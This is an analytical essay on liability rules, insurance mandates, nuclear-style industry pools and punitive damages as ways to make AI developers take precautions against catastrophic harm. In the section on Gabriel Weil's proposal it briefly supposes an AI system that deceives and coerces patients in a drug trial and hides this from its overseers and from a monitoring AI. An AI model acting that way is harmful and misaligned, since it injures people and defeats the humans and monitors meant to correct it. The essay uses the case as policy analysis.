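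The best evidence for this comes from *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011), in which Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White studied leaks from underground fuel tanks at petrol stations. Michigan had run a public fund that paid for cleaning up leaks without charging owners of old, leak-prone tanks more. After the state closed the fund and owners had to buy private insurance, leaks fell by more than 20%, partly because owners replaced bad tanks to get cheaper cover. But an insurer can find out a tank's age and material much more easily than it can find out how well a developer has tested a model.

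#### Insurers' other tools

Insurers can leave part of each loss with the policyholder by setting a deductible. With a flat premium and a deductible of $50 million, the developer in the example would spend $2 million on precaution. The deductible would have to be about $67 million for the developer to spend $4 million, and the insurance would then cover only a third of the loss. A developer with $20 million in assets could not pay either deductible, so deductibles work best for companies with more assets, which are the ones that need insurance least.

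An insurer can also refuse to cover a developer that lacks certain safeguards, or refuse to pay a claim if the developer broke the terms of the policy. In the example, an insurer that required $4 million of precaution could charge every developer the same premium and still get the right level of precaution, as long as it could check the spending and developers could not do without the cover. Inspections and monitoring help it check. Trout cites a study of American drivers who let insurers track their driving. They were already safer than average, and became 30% safer once the tracking started.

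Insurers sometimes pay for safety research that no policyholder would pay for alone. Suppose a better way of testing models would cost $30 million to develop and save each of six developers $10 million. No developer would pay for it alone, but an insurer covering all six would. American insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment that might start fires, and car insurers later financed crash tests.

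All of these tools need the law to make somebody pay for the harm. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, object to the idea that insurance without liability could make AI companies bear the costs they cause. A developer that expects to win every lawsuit has no reason to pay much for liability insurance, and its insurer has no reason to inspect the developer.

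### Trout's framework

Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only where its correction of an existing distortion outweighs the moral hazard it adds. A rich, well-informed developer that is certain to pay for any harm already spends $4 million on precaution, and buying insurance at the half-discount premium in the table would cut that to $2 million. An overconfident developer might believe that the risk is a quarter of its true size and spend nothing, in which case the same insurance would raise its spending to $2 million.

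But the overconfident developer wouldn't buy the insurance voluntarily. It thinks its expected loss is $2.5 million, so a premium of $7.5 million or more looks like a bad deal. This is one of Trout's reasons for making insurance compulsory.

Trout finds several distortions among frontier developers besides their limited assets:

- They are racing for a market that their leaders expect to be enormous, and a start-up that falls behind may lose its investors.
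- A developer pays the full cost of its safety research, but competitors can copy the results.
- A disaster at one company would damage the reputation of all of them, as the accident at Three Mile Island did for nuclear power, but each would rather let the others pay to prevent it.
- Founders of young companies tend to be overconfident, and the one that builds the most powerful systems fastest may be the one that most underestimates the danger.

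Anthropic's prospectus offers some support for the first point. EconoTimes reports that the company told investors that it might delay or withhold a model to do more safety testing, and that doing so could hurt its competitive position. Mowshowitz interprets the document to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

According to Trout, these distortions are worst for rare disasters that harm people who are not customers. Insurers have less to add when the victims are customers, because customers can take their business elsewhere. They also have less to add for small, frequent harms to strangers, such as copying an artist's work, because developers soon learn what such claims cost. Insurers can learn to price frequent harms from past claims, but they have almost no claims to learn from for the rare harms where they could contribute most.

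#### A narrow mandate

Trout proposes requiring only the few most advanced developers to buy insurance, and only against named catastrophic risks. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover from an insurer with a high financial rating. The policies would have to cover critical infrastructure failures and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, which ordinary policies exclude. He prefers this to a broad mandate with limits of around $100 million, under which insurers would compete for many small clients, spend little on understanding each one and wait for claims.

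Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that helps insurers price AI risk and provides AI cover. He did the research before he joined, and the company did not pay for it. A mandate would still create business for companies like AIUC.

Few insurers would offer such cover at present. Trout concludes from conversations with insurers that some might sell a few hundred million dollars of it, at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the limit, but that the market would probably fail for cover much above $500 million. He therefore wants developers to form a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its policyholders. If they refused, the government could make insurers jointly cover them, probably at a higher price.

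Members of a mutual have a reason to watch each other because they share losses. If six developers split losses equally, each would pay about $333 million of a $2 billion claim, even one caused by a competitor. They could also share the cost of safety research and lend the mutual their engineers, who know more about the risks than any insurer. Trout notes that federal law exempts insurers from many antitrust rules, although a mutual could not arbitrarily shut out a competitor.

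But a mutual covering the whole industry could also have a reason to keep standards low, because under negligence a safer practice at one company can make the rest look careless. Trout sees the same danger with any monopoly insurer, and for this reason thinks strict liability would work better with insurance.

The premium would have little effect on the richest developers. At 10% of the limit, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, or about 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the first half of 2026. If better precautions halved the premium, Anthropic would save $100 million a year. Its revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, so a new model that raised revenue by 10% would bring in about $130 million a week. Allowing for the cost of serving customers, the saving might offset the income lost by delaying that model for a week or two. The mandate would therefore have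 to work mainly through inspections and conditions of cover.

An insurer that can lose at most $2 billion is also indifferent between a disaster that costs $3 billion and one that costs $3 trillion. Trout expects efforts to prevent smaller catastrophes to make the largest ones less likely too. This is plausible when small and large catastrophes could start the same way, for example with the theft of a model. But the insurer would gain nothing from precautions that only reduce losses beyond the first $2 billion. For losses that large, Trout relies on government backstops.

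### What happened with cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, expect AI insurers to charge a nearly flat premium, because most cyber insurers do. In 2002, California required companies to notify people whose data had been stolen. Many of those people sued, and companies bought cyber insurance to cover the cost. In 2012, the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to help this market grow, hoping that insurers would spread good security practices as they had once spread sprinklers and smoke detectors.

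The cyber insurance market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff argue that it did little for security. Companies did not have to report most attacks, so insurers had poor data. The data also went out of date as attackers changed their methods, and a surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers. Insurers mostly judged clients by long questionnaires, which could miss gaps in security. For instance, a company could truthfully report that it required a second proof of identity at login, even though it had forgotten to turn this on for some old accounts. Most insurers based premiums on the client's revenue and industry, so better security did not lower them.

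Insurers can also reduce claims without reducing harm. After an attack, some insurers provide lawyers who stop the investigators from sharing their findings, even with the company that was attacked, because victims could use a written report in court. Suppose a report would cost the insurer $3 million in extra damages but prevent $2 million of harm to strangers next year. The insurer has a reason to keep the findings private, and the company doesn't learn how to prevent the next attack. Schwarcz and Wolff add that insurers may avoid collecting detailed records of incidents for the same reason, which makes risk even harder to price.

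#### Trout's replies

Trout accepts much of this history, including the part about lawyers, but thinks cyber insurance has improved. Insurers now scan clients' systems continuously rather than relying only on a yearly questionnaire, and they agree on a few safeguards that clients must have. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits insurers' caution with making two-factor authentication standard. For AI, Trout points out that testers can attack a live model cheaply, so an insurer can gather evidence before any accident. Such tests will mostly find the failures that testers think to look for.

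He also argues that crude prices are better than none. In 2017, the year of NotPetya, American cyber insurers paid out about 32 cents for each dollar of premiums, so they had charged enough overall, though this doesn't show that their clients were any safer. Crude prices can still limit the amount of risky activity, because a company pays higher premiums as it grows.

The earlier example of three products shows how much risk-based pricing is worth. The products would earn $20 million, $10 million and $5 million a year, and each would cause $10 million of expected harm without precautions. With no liability or insurance, the developer launches all three, and society gains $5 million. If insurance is compulsory and costs a flat $10 million for each product, only the first is profitable, and society gains $10 million. With a risk-priced premium, the developer launches the first two and spends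 $4 million on precautions for each, and society gains $18 million. Compared with having no liability or insurance, the flat premium achieves less than half of the improvement that the risk-priced premium does.

To address the lawyers' influence, Trout would require companies to disclose incidents and would make liability strict, since hiding evidence of carelessness helps less when companies are liable whether or not they were careless. Schwarcz and Wolff also want companies to report harm, but through regulation, along with compulsory audits and tests. California has taken a step in that direction with S.B. 53, which requires large AI companies to report risks and safeguards, with financial penalties of up to $1 million (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*). A penalty of that size would matter very little to a company with Anthropic's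 cash.

Schwarcz and Wolff have the stronger evidence about prices. But the comparison with cyber insurance applies less well to the narrow mandate. Cyber insurers have thousands of clients, and examining each one closely would cost too much, whereas a mutual for frontier developers would have perhaps half a dozen. Trout reports that insurers already give disproportionate attention to policies with limits above about $100 million.

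### The market in 2026

Most insurance for AI in 2026 comes from ordinary policies that were not written with AI in mind. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report by insurers, academics and staff of AI companies, covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It reports that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was in policies that neither mention them nor charge for them. This weakens the incentive to take precautions, because a business with such a policy pays the same whether or not it tests its agents, and may still be able to claim when one goes wrong.

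#### Exclusions

Insurers are beginning to exclude AI from these policies. Verisk, which writes standard wording for many American insurers, has introduced exclusions for generative AI that insurers can add to general liability policies. An exclusion removes the moral hazard by leaving the loss with the business. That improves the incentives of a business that can pay for the loss, but not of one that is already judgment-proof, whose victims also lose the insurance money.

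Exclusions may also move losses back to developers. Three developers supply the models behind more than 80% of business uses, so one fault could produce claims from thousands of policyholders at once. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by a failure of the underlying model until they understand this risk better. A business without cover would have more reason to seek payment from the developer. Sellers reports that Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit. Where such an indemnity applies, the developer bears the loss and is also the company best able to fix the model.

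#### Specialist cover and standards

AIUC, Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch are among the start-ups working on dedicated AI cover. In one survey, more than 90% of business leaders wanted insurance designed for generative AI, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. Trout and colleagues think businesses could buy billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if insurers shared data on incidents and agreed on definitions and tests. They expect private insurers to run out of capacity beyond the low tens of billions of dollars.

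Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated, since cyber insurance also began with small policies and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. But *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from CSIS, notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. It also cites an assessment that generative AI fails three of the industry's nine tests of whether a risk is insurable. The main problem is that insurers cannot see which models their clients use or verify the safeguards those clients claim to have. Even if the AI insurance market grows as Abraham and Sharkey expect, it would do little to encourage precaution if prices didn't closely reflect each client's risk.

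Insurers can make safeguards visible by tying cover to a standard that an outside auditor can check. AIUC, for example, has written its own standard for AI agents and offers insurance to companies that meet it. An insurer has more reason to set a demanding standard than a consultant paid only for the audit, because the insurer pays the claims. But if courts come to treat meeting the standard as proof of reasonable care, a developer liable only for negligence will have no reason to do more than it requires. AI also changes quickly, so the standard needs frequent revision, and Trout and colleagues want insurers to repeat their tests throughout the year.

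#### Self-insurance

The largest technology companies often insure themselves through a captive, a subsidiary that covers only its parent. Google and Microsoft both have one. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that OpenAI had discussed setting one up, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle claims.

Self-insurance adds no moral hazard, because the company still bears its own losses. But a captive insurer will not correct its owner's overconfidence or tell the owner to delay a launch, and it has no reason to pay for research that helps competitors. So Trout would not let developers use captives to satisfy his insurance mandate. Without a mandate, he expects the richest companies to insure themselves against catastrophes, while smaller ones pay very high premiums or go uninsured.

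## The nuclear liability pool and the AI proposals modelled on it

In the 1950s, American electricity companies wanted to build nuclear reactors, but a bad accident could cost more than they or their insurers could pay. This is much the same problem that Anthropic describes in its prospectus. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the industry's liability. Since 1975, the Act has made the operators of all large reactors help pay for a serious accident at any one of them. Several proposals for AI copy parts of this system.

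### How the Price-Anderson Act works

The Act divides the cost of an accident into layers. The table uses figures from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurers of the site where the accident happened | The first $500 million |
| Industry pool | The operators of all 95 reactors in the pool, equally | Up to $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
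| Surcharge | The same operators | Up to 5% more, or about $750 million in total |
| Harm above the cap of about $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

Operators must buy as much private cover as insurers will sell, which is currently $500 million for each site, however many reactors it has. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, this cover cost the average site about $1.5 million in 2025. Operators pay nothing into the industry pool until the damages from an accident exceed the private cover. After that, they pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. The yearly limit helps operators stay solvent, but victims may have to wait for their money.

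The Act also channels liability to the operator. If a supplier's faulty valve causes a meltdown, the operator's cover pays the victims. After a severe release of radiation, the operator must give up most of its legal defences, which makes its liability close to strict.

The largest test so far came in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Insurers had $140 million available. They advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over economic losses. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, the insurers had paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The first layer covered all of it, so other operators paid nothing. No American accident has reached the industry pool.

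### Whether operators watch each other

Sharing losses gives operators a reason to watch each other, but it also protects the operator that causes an accident from most of the loss. Suppose a company with a single reactor causes $16.3 billion of harm. Its insurers pay $500 million, and the operators of the other 94 reactors pay $15.6 billion. The company itself pays about $166 million, which is about 1% of the harm and the same amount that any other company with one reactor pays.

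Operators' incentive to watch one another is also modest. If every reactor had a one in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that emptied the pool, an operator's expected cost would be about $1.6 million a year per reactor. Halving the risk at every plant would save the operator about $800,000 a year per reactor.

Operators can lose much more from the public's reaction to an accident. Trout notes that after the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut nearly all its reactors for several years. A large reactor sells roughly $1 million of electricity a day, so closing it for six months would cost more than the American pool's maximum charge.

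The history of peer review suggests that this fear mattered more than the pool did. The pool had existed for four years when a reactor at Three Mile Island melted down, but the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) only after the accident, when it expected much stricter regulation. INPO inspects plants and spreads good practices. Operators must join it to insure their own plants with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's mutual insurer.

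Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, reports that commentators have found INPO very effective. In one case, a utility ignored INPO's warnings, so INPO sent them to the company's board and the federal regulator, which helped force out the utility's two top executives. Trout also credits American Nuclear Insurers, which sends specialist engineers to inspect plants. Because it sells all the liability cover in the first layer, it can be strict without losing customers to a competitor.

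Nuclear plants did become more reliable. The average American reactor had about seven unplanned shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. It is hard to say how much peer review or insurers contributed, because federal regulation also became stricter. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) points to another cause, the financial incentive to keep reactors running. When utilities sold reactors to companies with a stronger incentive of this kind, safety did not get worse, and by some measures it improved. INPO's peer reviewers and the regulator both missed years of corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid by 2002.

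### The subsidy above the cap

Critics call the cap a subsidy because operators do not pay for harm above it. According to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, Fukushima caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. That accident involved three reactors, so the cap for a similar one in the United States would be $47.8 billion, and victims or taxpayers would bear at least $42 billion.

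One way to value the subsidy is to multiply the harm above the cap by its probability. If a reactor had a one in 100,000 chance each year of causing $90 billion of harm, the subsidy would be about $740,000 a year. If the chance were one in 10,000, the subsidy would be $7.4 million a year.

Published estimates of the subsidy differ by even more. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell's *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit* (1990) put it at about $22 million per reactor a year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office's *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008) estimated about $600,000, less than 1% of the cost of power from a new reactor. The table applies these figures to the 95 reactors now in the pool, without adjusting for inflation.

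| Estimate | Per reactor per year | All 95 reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell | $22 million | $2.1 billion |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | $2.3 million | $220 million |
| Congressional Budget Office | $0.6 million | $57 million |

A cap reduces precaution only if it is lower than what the developer could have paid. In the earlier example of a $100 million harm, a cap of $50 million would halve a rich developer's spending on precaution but would not affect a developer with $20 million. Anthropic has $131 billion in cash, so a cap at the nuclear level of $16.3 billion would greatly reduce how much the company could lose.

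### Trout's capped liability for developers

Trout's 2024 paper proposes a much higher cap. Frontier developers would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Lawmakers might define these by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, or whether they involved critical infrastructure or weapons of mass destruction. A developer could not avoid liability by showing that it had been careful, but it could still argue that a claimant had wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit it. Nobody else would be liable, and the developer would have to carry insurance.

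In response to the moral hazard objection, Trout argues that bankruptcy already limits what a company pays, so a cap well above what developers own, combined with compulsory insurance, would make them pay more than they do now. He suggests that raising the cap far beyond about $200 billion would reduce AI development without making developers more careful. He thinks premiums would be unaffordable without any cap.

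Insurance probably could not fill the gap below a $200 billion cap, since Trout himself later expected the market to fail far below that level. Even at the prices he reported for much smaller policies, $200 billion of cover would cost $12 billion to $20 billion a year, roughly Anthropic's revenue for one quarter. A smaller developer would have some insurance but would still be judgment-proof for most of the harm below the cap.

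Making the developer exclusively liable would reduce litigation and stop one accident from producing claims on many companies' insurance policies. But a power company that ignored the developer's safety instructions would owe its victims nothing. Trout and colleagues point out that exclusive liability usually limits only whom victims can sue, so the developer could still try to recover money from the power company.

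Contracts could also shift the cost unfairly. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that has published a model bill for strict liability, says that frontier developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that can do little to test or fix the AI model. If courts enforced those contracts, the developer would pay first under exclusive liability, but the smaller company would ultimately bear the cost.

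#### An Illinois bill without a pool

A 2026 Illinois bill, SB 3444, would give developers a more generous limit. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that the bill would protect a developer from suits over "critical harms" if the developer did not act intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. Critical harms include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and property damage of at least $1 billion.

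This could make a larger disaster cheaper for the developer. A developer that negligently caused $900 million of property damage could owe all of it, while one that caused $1.1 billion could owe nothing. The bill encourages developers to publish reports but creates no industry pool to pay victims. According to CSIS, Illinois did pass a different frontier AI law in July 2026, which requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

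### A government indemnity with surveyed fees

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes charging developers in advance for harms too large for any company or insurer to pay for. The government would promise to cover such harms, and developers would have to pay a fee for each training run of a model above a certain size. If a run had a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, the fee would be $1 billion. Halving the risk would save the developer $500 million, even if it could never have paid for the disaster.

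Nuclear operators once paid fees for a federal indemnity too, but the government based them on each plant's maximum power output. As Trout says, these fees gave operators no reason to take more care once they had chosen a plant's size.

#### How the survey would work

A government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do. In a yearly survey, experts, including the developers' own, would estimate how likely each disaster was. The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer. They earn more if their answer is more common than respondents predicted.

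Suppose 30% of experts say that a training run has more than a 1% chance of causing a disaster, but on average the experts predicted that only 20% would say so. Those who gave that answer score the natural logarithm of 30/20, or about 0.41. The rest score the natural logarithm of 70/80, or about −0.13. People who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than others do. An honest respondent can therefore expect others to underestimate how common that opinion is, so honesty is the best strategy as long as most others are honest.

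Developers would still have a reason to understate the risk. If the fee were $1 billion and depended on the average of 100 estimates, a developer that answered zero instead of 0.1% would save about $10 million. Trout suggests either making the rewards for honesty much larger or ignoring a developer's answer when calculating its own fee. Most respondents would be independent experts, and the government would fine collusion and reward whistleblowers.

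Ignoring a developer's own risk estimate when setting its fee would remove its reason to understate the risk, but would give it a reason to exaggerate, because a higher estimate would raise its competitors' fees. Trout mentions this incentive as an obstacle to collusion, but it could also make the fees too high.

A larger problem is that Trout recommends basing the fee on effective compute (computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms). His sample survey question is about the risk from a model trained with a given amount of compute. If every developer paid the same fee for the same amount of compute, the fee would discourage large models but not reward better safeguards. The survey would have to cover each developer separately to avoid repeating the mistake in the nuclear fees.

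#### Spending the fees on safety research

Trout would use some of the fees to match developers' contributions to safety research. Under his formula, called quadratic financing, a project's total funding equals the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If six developers each gave $1 million, the project would receive $36 million, of which the government would pay $30 million. If a single developer gave $6 million, the government would add nothing. The formula rewards research that many developers find useful, though a developer might try to collect extra money by pretending to be several contributors.

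### Friedman's shared residual liability

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that AI developers cover the damages a bankrupt competitor could not pay. The idea comes from state insurance guaranty associations, through which insurers cover the unpaid claims of a failed insurer. Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, which regulators could estimate from its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

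Suppose a developer with $100 billion causes $400 billion of harm. It would pay all $100 billion, and the other developers would owe the remaining $300 billion. If one of those other developers accounted for 30% of their combined riskiness, it would owe $90 billion.

The developer responsible would lose no more than it does under existing law, so the rule wouldn't directly give it a reason to take more care. Any improvement would have to come from its competitors. If the chance of this disaster was 0.1% a year, halving it would be worth $150 million a year to the other developers together, but only $45 million to one with a 30% share. If persuading the careless developer cost $60 million, the others would all gain from cooperating, but none would do it alone.

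In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman expects developers to solve this by agreeing on safety standards, sharing research or forming a mutual insurer. He presents this freedom to choose as an advantage, because developers know more about their technology than regulators do.

Friedman also answers the objection that sharing losses encourages carelessness. If the other developers pay only after the responsible developer has spent everything it has, that developer bears as much of the loss as it can. This is a clear improvement on the nuclear pool, where the operator at fault may pay only 1%. Friedman would consider exceptions for a developer whose safety work was too valuable to lose. Such a developer could receive the others' money as a loan, or lose access to government grants. If a developer were still careless, its competitors would have more reason to watch it.

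The formula for dividing the loss is less convincing. Computing power and revenue mostly measure a developer's size, so better safeguards would not reduce its share of the loss unless regulators also found a way to measure the safeguards.

### How AI differs from nuclear power

In 1957, nuclear insurers had few accidents to learn from, as AI insurers do now. They relied on engineers' models of what could go wrong, and Trout expects AI insurers to do the same. But a reactor can run for 40 years with much the same design, while AI developers release new models every few months. A year's nuclear cover costs about 0.3% of the $500 million limit. No one sells catastrophic AI cover, but it would cost at least 20 times as much.

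*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the federal government make insurers price hypothetical AI disasters, as it already does for terrorist attacks. CSIS wants a national database of AI incidents before Congress sets the size of any federal backstop. Friedman's plan depends less on such estimates because developers would pay only after a harm occurred. But they would still need some idea of how likely a harm was to decide how much to spend on preventing it.

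#### Competition and secrecy

When American nuclear operators set up INPO, most were local monopolies, so they lost no customers by sharing what they knew. AI developers compete for the same customers. In the example above, halving a competitor's risk was worth $45 million a year to the developer with a 30% share. A new model that raised Anthropic's revenue by 10% would bring in an extra $45 million in less than three days. A developer reviewing a competitor's model could also have a commercial reason to call it unsafe.

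Trout's survey partly avoids the secrecy problem, because developers could report how large they thought a risk was without revealing how their models worked. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Rune Kvist and Dattani (2026) develop Trout's earlier idea of a mutual insurer, which would also investigate its members' incidents. They argue that ordinary lawsuits mostly end in settlements written by lawyers, so experts never find out what went wrong. A mutual could also refuse to cover a careless member, a power that Friedman's rule does not provide by itself.

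In November 2026, the White House's AI task force recommended easing liability to encourage disclosure (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). This might reveal more incidents, but if companies could avoid paying victims by reporting the harm, they would have less incentive to prevent it. The aviation system that CSIS wants to copy gives pilots only limited protection from enforcement when they report a near miss.

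#### Developers outside the pool

Nobody can legally run a commercial reactor in the United States without a federal licence, so operators of large reactors cannot avoid the pool. An AI developer in China with no American assets could publish a model's weights without joining an AI pool. If American developers paid $1 billion for each training run and foreign ones paid nothing, some customers would switch to foreign models. The government could charge foreign companies that sell access to their models in the United States, but charging for weights that anyone can download would be much harder.

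For American developers of open-weight models, Trout's fee has an advantage over payments after a harm, because the government collects it before anyone can copy the model. The fee should be higher if the developer plans to publish the weights.

Any membership rule also needs a threshold, which developers can try to stay below. In the nuclear industry, reactors under 100 megawatts do not contribute to the pool. A proposed plant with six 77-megawatt reactors would therefore stay outside it, despite producing 462 megawatts in total. Friedman warns that regulations based on a model's size could miss smaller models that become dangerous. The membership rules for his pool would have the same problem.

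#### Antitrust law

Competitors who agree on safety standards may also agree to delay products or keep out new companies. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive an antitrust challenge, but suggests that Congress add an explicit exemption to remove the doubt. A narrow exemption could cover safety tests and incident reports without allowing developers to discuss prices. If membership were compulsory, a mutual would also need rules to stop large developers from setting standards that only they could afford.

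#### Harm larger than the pool

Friedman's pool can pay only what its members own. If six developers each had Anthropic's $131 billion, together they would have $786 billion, about 5% of what the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States. They might have much less after a disaster, because investors and customers would probably leave the whole industry. The nuclear pool reduces this danger by spreading payments over several years. Catastrophe bonds avoid it by putting investors' money in a trust beforehand, but Trout and colleagues say this makes them expensive.

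Other proposals add the government as a final layer. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) suggests compulsory private insurance, an industry pool and federal reinsurance. Its pool would cover frequent, smaller losses, whereas the nuclear pool covers rare, large ones. CSIS prefers the nuclear arrangement, with an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars and federal money above it.

A federal backstop would cost the government nothing if it were never used, as CSIS says, but the promise could still affect precaution. If federal money started at $30 billion and Anthropic owed nothing above that, the company would have less reason to prevent a $100 billion disaster that it could have paid for itself. A backstop that started only after the developer had spent its own money would avoid this problem. Trout and colleagues add that the government could demand security measures or fees in return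 for its promise.

Only Trout's indemnity fee charges the developer in proportion to the full expected harm of a disaster that nobody could pay for, even human extinction, which would leave nobody to compensate. But the fee would depend heavily on estimates that nobody could check. For a $100 trillion disaster, the fee would be $1 billion if the estimated chance were 0.001% and $100 billion if it were 0.1%. Trout prefers this system to Weil's punitive damages for near misses, which he expects to give developers a less clear signal.

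## Gabriel Weil's proposal: punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, would charge developers for catastrophic risk after a small accident that could have been a very large one, whereas Trout's indemnity fee would charge them before anything had gone wrong. Weil set out the idea in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

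Weil is concerned with uninsurable risks, which are risks of harm so large that nobody could collect damages for it. The harm might bankrupt the developer and its insurers, stop the courts from working, or kill everyone.

In the podcast interview AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil describes a developer with a one in a million chance of causing human extinction and a 50% chance of making $100 billion, so its expected gain is $50 billion. If a life is worth $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use, a one in a million chance of killing eight billion people has an expected cost of $80 billion. If other people gain less than $30 billion from the product, the world would be better off without it, but the developer would still release it.

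Weil's answer is to look for near misses, which are harms small enough to compensate but caused by the same kind of failure that could cause an uninsurable one. Weil gives the example of an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces patients into joining, and hides this from the people in charge and from a second AI system monitoring it. The drug makes the patients ill and they sue. The developer presumably thought the system was safe, and could not have been confident that it would fail in such a limited way.

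Suppose 100 patients each lose $100,000, and the court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so Weil would have the developer pay each patient $20 million in punitive damages on top of $100,000 in compensation.

### The formula

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives the punitive damages for each victim as:

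S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

| Symbol | Meaning | In the clinical trial |
|---|---|---|
| S | Punitive damages for this victim | $20 million |
| N | Expected uninsurable harm from the developer's conduct | $2 billion |
| CP | This victim's compensatory damages | $100,000 |
| CT | Total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct | $10 million |
| EP | How far precautions against this victim's injury also reduce the uninsurable risk | Equal to EA |
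| EA | The average of EP over all the compensable harms | Equal to EP |

The first ratio divides N among the victims according to their losses. The second gives more to victims whose injuries are closely related to the uninsurable risk. The second ratio equals one in the clinical trial because all the patients suffered the same kind of injury.

The word "expected" in the definition of CT makes a large difference. Suppose a system has a 0.01% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, so N is $100 million a year. It also has a 1% chance each year of a near miss that does $10 million of harm, so CT is $100,000 a year. When the near miss happens, the victims' losses are 100 times CT, so their punitive damages are 100 times N, or $10 billion. This applies the ordinary damages multiplier to a harm that has not happened. A 1% chance of paying $10 billion costs the developer an expected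 $100 million a year, the same as the expected harm from the catastrophe.

But Weil also writes that a court could estimate CT from the harm the system has actually done. CT would then be $10 million and the punitive damages only $100 million. The developer would expect to pay $1 million a year, a hundredth of the right amount. The clinical trial example uses actual harm too, so its $2 billion total is right only if a near miss was certain. If the chance was 20%, the total should be $10 billion.

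The award must be larger when near misses are rarer, and a developer may be unable to pay it. If the chance of a near miss were 1% a year, the right award would be $10 billion, which Anthropic could pay from its $131 billion in cash. At 0.05% a year, the right award would be $200 billion, which Anthropic could not pay. For the extinction risk that costs $80 billion, Anthropic could pay the right award only if the chance of a near miss were at least 61%.

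The formula also needs a boundary between the harms that compensation covers and the harms that belong in N. Weil used $1 trillion in his article, although he told AXRP that insurance policies tended to stop at around $10 billion. He would start with a low boundary and raise it for a developer that could show it had more insurance. A developer with a $100 billion policy, for example, would owe punitive damages only for the risk of harms above $100 billion. This would give developers a reason to buy more insurance, if insurers offered it.

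### What a fixed award would reward

Suppose courts charged every developer $10 billion for a near miss of this kind. A developer could halve its near misses by keeping its AI agents out of work where people are likely to get hurt and sue, such as medicine. It could halve the risk of catastrophe by better protecting its model from theft by terrorists. The table shows the effect of each measure, with the last three columns in millions of dollars a year.

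| Measure | Chance of a near miss | Chance of a catastrophe | Expected harm from catastrophes | Expected punitive damages, fixed award | Expected punitive damages, Weil's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.01% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Halves near misses only | 0.5% | 0.01% | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Halves catastrophes only | 1% | 0.005% | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Halves both | 0.5% | 0.005% | 50 | 50 | 50 |

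With a fixed award, keeping agents out of medicine saves the developer $50 million a year in punitive damages but does not reduce the larger risk. Protecting the model saves society $50 million a year but does not change the punitive damages. The developer gains only a reduction in its own risk of ruin, which would be worth about $6.6 million a year to a company with Anthropic's cash. If each measure cost $20 million, the developer would keep its agents out of medicine but would not protect the model.

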